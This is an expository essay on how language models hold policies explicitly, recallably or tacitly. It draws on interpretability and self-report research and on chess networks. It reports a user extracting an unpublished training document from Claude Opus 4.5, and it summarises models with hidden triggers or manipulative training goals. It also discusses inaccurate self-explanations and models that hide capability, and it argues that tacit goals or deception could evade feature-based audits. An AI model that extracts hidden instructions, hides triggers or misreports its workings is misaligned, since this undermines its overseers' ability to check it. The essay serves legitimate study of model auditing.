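A developer who wants a language model to prefer cautious options can write that policy in the prompt, train the model on a text that states the policy so that the model can recall it later, or train it on examples of cautious choices that never mention caution. If a user offers each of the three resulting models a choice between a sure $50 and a coin toss for $120, all of them might take the $50. As with the three adding devices, an observer can't tell from the answer alone how each model represents what it seems to know.

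### A policy in the prompt

Developers usually put instructions in a system prompt, a text that comes before the user's messages. Suppose it contains the sentence "Prefer the cautious option." This sentence is explicit for the same reasons that a fact in the prompt is. If the developer changes "cautious" to "bold", a good model chooses the coin toss.

The sentence is an instruction, so unlike "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", it can't be false. It also leaves out details the model needs. Someone might ask whether to keep their savings in cash, which loses value to inflation, or in shares, which may fall next year. The cautious choice depends on when they need the money, which the prompt doesn't specify. The developer could add a definition of caution, but the model would still have to apply it, and the same would be true of any further sentences, as Achilles found with the Tortoise. So the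 policy is explicit, but the model can follow it only because training has given it tacit know-how about caution.

### A policy that the model can recall

OpenAI introduced a method of this kind, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024. Its researchers put the relevant parts of the company's written safety policies in a model's prompt and had the model reason about them before answering. They kept the answers that another model, which could also read the policies, rated highly. Then they deleted the policies from the prompts and trained a model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers, so that it learned to recall the policies. Finally, they trained it further by rewarding answers that followed the policies.

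Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave and why. Claude uses the constitution to write training material, some of which teaches later versions what the constitution contains. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a long text about its values and character that Anthropic had not published. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on that document.

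A rule that a model can write out like this is potentially explicit, and it becomes explicit once the model writes it in its reasoning. But this describes only how the model represents the rule's wording, and the model may not use the rule when it answers. A person who can recite the Highway Code may still drive badly. The same training that taught the model the rule also rewarded it directly for cautious answers, so it may give such answers without using the rule.

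We could test whether the written rule affects the model's choice by letting the model begin its reasoning, changing "prefer the cautious option" to "prefer the bold option" in what it has written, and letting it continue. If it now takes the coin toss, it was using the rule, like the chess program with a list of priorities. If it still takes the $50 and doesn't mention the change, the written rule probably had no effect and the model holds the policy tacitly. Real models may well rely partly on the written rule and partly on a tacit policy.

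### A policy learned from examples

In January 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published a well-known experiment on policies that a model learns only from examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions that offered a safer and a riskier option, always with the riskier one as the training answer. The examples never used words such as "risk". They then asked the model about itself, with no examples in the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one question, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?", and the model's answer, "Risk-seeking".

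Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on smaller models with a much smaller change to the weights. They made a rank-one change to one layer of Google's Gemma 2, the kind of change ROME makes to edit a fact. They asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, which way it thought they had trained it, and where it would place itself on a scale from 0 to 100. All of its answers matched its training. Another model, trained to write insecure code, described itself correctly in 85% of its answers. A third, trained to get users to say a secret word without saying it first itself, revealed the word in 56% or 66% of its answers, depending on the word.

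None of these models uses a sentence about its policy when it acts, so the policy is tacit in Dennett's sense. The sentence "I am risk-seeking" is potentially explicit, because the models can produce it when somebody asks.

### Why the self-descriptions are correct

The training did not reward the models for describing themselves, so it probably did not store the description as a separate item. A model might instead derive the description by working out internally what it would choose and describing the result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this self-simulation.

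Another possibility is that the model infers the description from a familiar type of character. Its training data includes a great many gamblers and daredevils, who take risks and also describe themselves as people who do. Training on risky choices may move the model towards such a character, including the way that character describes itself. Something like this happens in other cases. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model that had learned to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it came from the 19th century.

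Wang, Engels and colleagues found evidence for this kind of explanation in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They trained the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on either risky or safe choices. The training amounted to adding a vector in nearly the same direction to the activations for any text, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Adding a single vector to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, also produced correct self-descriptions. For the cautious model, the top ten words that the vector made more likely included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce", along with "clarinet". They suggest that the original model already had a general representation of risk and caution, which many of its circuits used, and that training found it.

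Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risky choices and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. This suggests that the models acquired a new trait each time, since a general ability to inspect themselves would presumably have produced more similar vectors.

But a familiar character can't explain every correct report. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as condos or loans according to randomly generated preferences, in which natural light might matter far more than quiet surroundings. No stock character has exactly those preferences, yet the models could say roughly how much each attribute mattered to their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* gives the correlations between reported and actual importance as 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. They rose to about 0.75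 after the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate reports.

Two toy networks suggest how this could work. Both have an activation for how risky each option is, which is 0 for the sure $50 and 1 for the coin toss. The wired network scores each option as −1 × risk, where −1 is a weight. The $50 scores 0 and the toss scores −1, so it takes the $50. The dial network has another activation, c, and scores each option as −c × risk. It also outputs "cautious" if c is above 0 and "bold" if c is below 0.

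With c = 1, the dial network takes the $50 and describes itself as cautious. If training changes c to −1, it takes the toss and describes itself as bold, although nobody trained it to change its description. If training changes the wired network's weight from −1 to 1, that network also takes the toss. But the part that produces descriptions has no access to that weight, so if the network called itself cautious before, it still does.

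Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, saw a real model go through something like the change from wired to dial. They trained Qwen3, an open model with 32 billion weights, to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters with random preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose washing machines by price, noise and three other attributes. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report anything.

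Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the later version relied on changes five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that the preferences had moved to where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could reach them. A smaller version of Qwen3, with 40 layers, never learned to report accurately when they trained all its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

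A correct self-description is therefore good evidence that one cause affects both the model's behavior and its self-description, but poor evidence that the model stores a sentence about itself. For a common trait such as risk-taking, that cause is probably a concept the model already had, but for random preferences, training must have introduced it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Models can also describe themselves fluently but wrongly. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with substitutes that are easier to read and followed which features affected which. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits and, much like an entry in an addition table, matched numbers ending in 6 and 9 with a sum ending in 5. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, the only number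 in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, although they had found nothing inside the model that carried a 1. According to the reply, it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added that to 3 and 5.

The model probably learned to explain addition from texts that explain the school method, and learned to add by having to predict correct answers. These are separate skills, and nothing in training made them agree. The rule for carrying is explicit in the model's explanation, but the model doesn't use it to add. The method it does use is tacit, as in the calculator.

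Betley's models had an easier question because they were asked what they tend to choose, not how they choose it. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, the experiments with random preferences have a similar limit, since they test stable traits rather than the computation behind any one answer. The model also had a familiar description available for both risk-taking and arithmetic, but it was accurate only for risk-taking.

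### Whether a policy has to be a feature

If asking can mislead us, we might look for the policy inside the model. The usual method is to search the activations for features, which are directions that researchers interpret as representing a property. Lewis Smith, who worked on such methods at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that much of this research made two doubtful assumptions, that networks represent everything as directions and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones, which would be enough only if both assumptions were true.

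Smith took his main argument from "Styles of Mental Representation". A chess network may well represent the board explicitly, but it then has to choose a move on the represented board, which is as hard as choosing one on the real board. At some point it must simply act. It might produce legal knight moves through many small circuits, none of which represents the rule for knights. A program that prefers one move to another after searching thousands of continuations has a record of its decision, but the reason for it is spread over the whole search. Bacteria behave as if they wanted many descendants, although nothing in them represents descendants. If an AI system's goals, or a tendency to deceive, were tacit in this way, a list of features would not include them.

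Smith's other arguments were about what a feature means. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. This method would fail for something like a program's loop counter, which the program uses internally but which corresponds to nothing in the input.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident. He thought the strong view had probably always faced a fatal objection, which is that if a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something would then have to understand the feature. He added that the field had mostly moved away from the strong view, though people still found feature-finding tools useful for exploring a model.

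The supposedly fatal objection seems weaker than the others, because Fodor's reply to Ryle works here too. The next layer only has to respond to a feature, and that response can be wired in. So a network could work entirely with readable features, provided we also count the connections between them. But that means checking a list of features alone isn't enough. The wired network has one activation for the risk of each of the two options. Both are easy to read, but we can't learn from them whether the network favors risk, because that preference is in the weight. In the addition study, too, the researchers found the method only by tracing how features affected one another.

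### Directions for traits

The dial network shows that a preference can also have an activation of its own, and researchers have found many directions that seem to work like this. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues described a way to find what they called persona vectors. They started from a description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user, and had a model answer the same questions when instructed to show the trait and when instructed to avoid it. The vector was the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Adding the flattery vector to the activations made the model flatter people without being told to.

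Chen and colleagues also studied models that came to show a trait after further training. The training had moved the activations along the vector for that trait, and the size of the shift correlated with how strongly the models showed the trait afterwards, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. This is fairly good evidence that such directions are involved when a model acquires a trait in the ordinary way. Using the vector to produce flattery might not show this by itself, since an exception in the code can likewise make the hospital's program accept penicillin.

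Even so, a direction of this kind seems to be one cause of a policy, not the policy itself. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it keeps a room at, but only because a switch responds to the dial. Likewise, later layers, not the vector for caution, supply the information that the $50 is the cautious option and that caution should count in its favour.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks if a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. They could produce this behaviour by adding a single vector, which was the same whether or not the phrase was there. The condition "if the phrase appears" must therefore have been in how the rest of the network responded to the vector. They found some evidence that the vector made the model's attention pick up information from the trigger phrase. The model was bad at reporting that it had a trigger.

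So a direction for caution can explicitly represent the trait if later layers read it the way the dial network reads c, but the resulting policy is still tacit.

### Habits in chess-playing networks

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model only on the written records of 16 million chess games. A simple classifier could identify what stood on each square from the model's activations with 99.6% accuracy. Karvonen also erased a piece from the model's internal representation of the board without changing the written record. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. The model therefore uses this representation to choose moves, so the position is explicit in its activations.

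Nobody seems to have found a habit of play in the same form. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) extracted features from the activations of Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that learned by playing against itself. The features they describe include ones for an enemy knight, the squares a bishop can reach, an exchange of queens and a threat of checkmate. *Chessformer* (2026) did something similar with Maia-3, a network that imitates human players, and found many features for tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Neither paper mentions a feature for a habit such as getting the queen out early.

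This is weak evidence that no such feature exists. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the positions in which it is most active. If a feature made a network prefer queen moves in every position, it would be active everywhere, so no positions would stand out. Wang and colleagues could identify their constant vector because they could compare the trained model with the model from before the training.

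Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a habit of caution in Leela. They worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move, usually a sacrifice, and the last layers replaced it, mostly with a quiet move. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the one it chose.

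When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. They computed the direction of that change from how activations affected a standard measure of threats, rather than finding it as a component of the network, and they say they can't explain exactly how the network implements its caution. The caution in these positions also doesn't match Leela's training targets. When they ran the search that produces those targets on each puzzle, it favoured the winning move in 99.4% of them. The habit is probably a side effect of learning what usually works, like the early queen moves in the counting program.

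In one puzzle, a leaning towards the queen was visible even before the first layer, when the network's highest-ranked moves were queen moves. In later layers, the highest-ranked moves were captures, then checks, and finally the winning knight sacrifice.

A single attention head, one of the units that make up an attention step, in a small version of Maia-3 may be the closest anyone has come to locating a habit. *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* reports that removing this head raised the network's scores for bad knight moves by 0.78 on average when the moves attacked nothing, but by only 0.27 when they attacked something. Scores for forks by pawns hardly changed. If one head lowers the scores of pointless knight moves in general, then by Davies's test the network has tacit knowledge of a rule against them. The researcher had earlier called this head a fork detector,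 after experiments that used only forks by knights, so anyone checking a list of features and heads by their labels would have missed the habit.

Some chess networks do get a policy as a token, because their designers built an input for it. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a network that accepts a playing style in plain English. Telling it to castle queenside and attack with the pawns raised the share of games in which it castled queenside from 13% to 94%. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input instead. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised this rating from 700 to 2500 without changing the weights. The attention heads that mattered most for forks were then, on average, between half a layer and almost a whole layer deeper in the eight-layer network.

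Maia-3 represents a player's rating explicitly, but not a weak player's habits, which come from how all the layers respond to the rating. If Maia-3 brought its queen out early at a beginner's rating, as beginners do, the rating might be the only token that caused the move.

### Checking a policy

Someone who wants to know whether a model is really cautious can read its internals, ask it, or watch what it does. How much each method reveals depends on how the model holds the policy:

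| How the model holds the policy | Reading | Asking | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit in the prompt | Anyone can read the prompt | The model can quote the rule | Shows whether the model obeys the rule |
| Potentially explicit, as a text it can recall | There is nothing to read until the model recalls the text. Editing the recalled text then shows whether it matters | The model can recite the rule, which is weak evidence that it follows it | Shows whether behaviour and text agree |
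| Tacit, with a direction for the trait | Works best when an earlier version of the model is available for comparison | Works if the direction also affects what the model says about itself | Shows the trait in the situations tried |
| Tacit, with no such direction | Someone has to trace how features affect one another | Likely to produce a familiar description, which may be false | Often the best evidence there is |

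Most of a model's policies come from ordinary training, and asking the model about them works badly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models on nine behaviours, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and asked each model to predict its own results. Predictions made from a description of the situation alone had a correlation of 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was just as high (0.28) when they were asked about capable AI agents in general. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. So they seem to infer their self-descriptions from a familiar type, the AI assistant.

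Training can improve the reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains small additions to a model's weights that lead the model to report behaviours it has learned. But a plausible report may have nothing to do with what produced the behaviour, as with the model that added 36 and 59, so it helps to check the report itself.

Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of the change made by training contributed to a model's choices and to its reports. In 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, the two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. This comparison could eventually let us judge whether to trust a report without knowing the right answer, but so far they have tried it only on made-up characters.

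One weakness of watching a model's behavior is that the model may never meet the situation that matters. Suppose a model is cautious except when more than a million dollars is at stake, which happens in one request out of 10,000. Someone who watches it handle 1,000 random requests has about a 90% chance of never seeing the exception (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). If the exception were a sentence in the prompt, they would find it in a minute by reading the prompt.

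The other weakness is that behaviour can understate what a model can do. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, an earlier relative of Maia-3, in more than a million positions where it blundered at the lowest rating and found the best move at higher ones. A classifier could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's activations with about 96% accuracy at every rating. When they retrained only the last layer, the network found the best move in 82.8% of these positions at the lowest ratings, up from 14.4%. Someone who had only watched it play at the lowest ratings would have concluded that it couldn't detect the threats.
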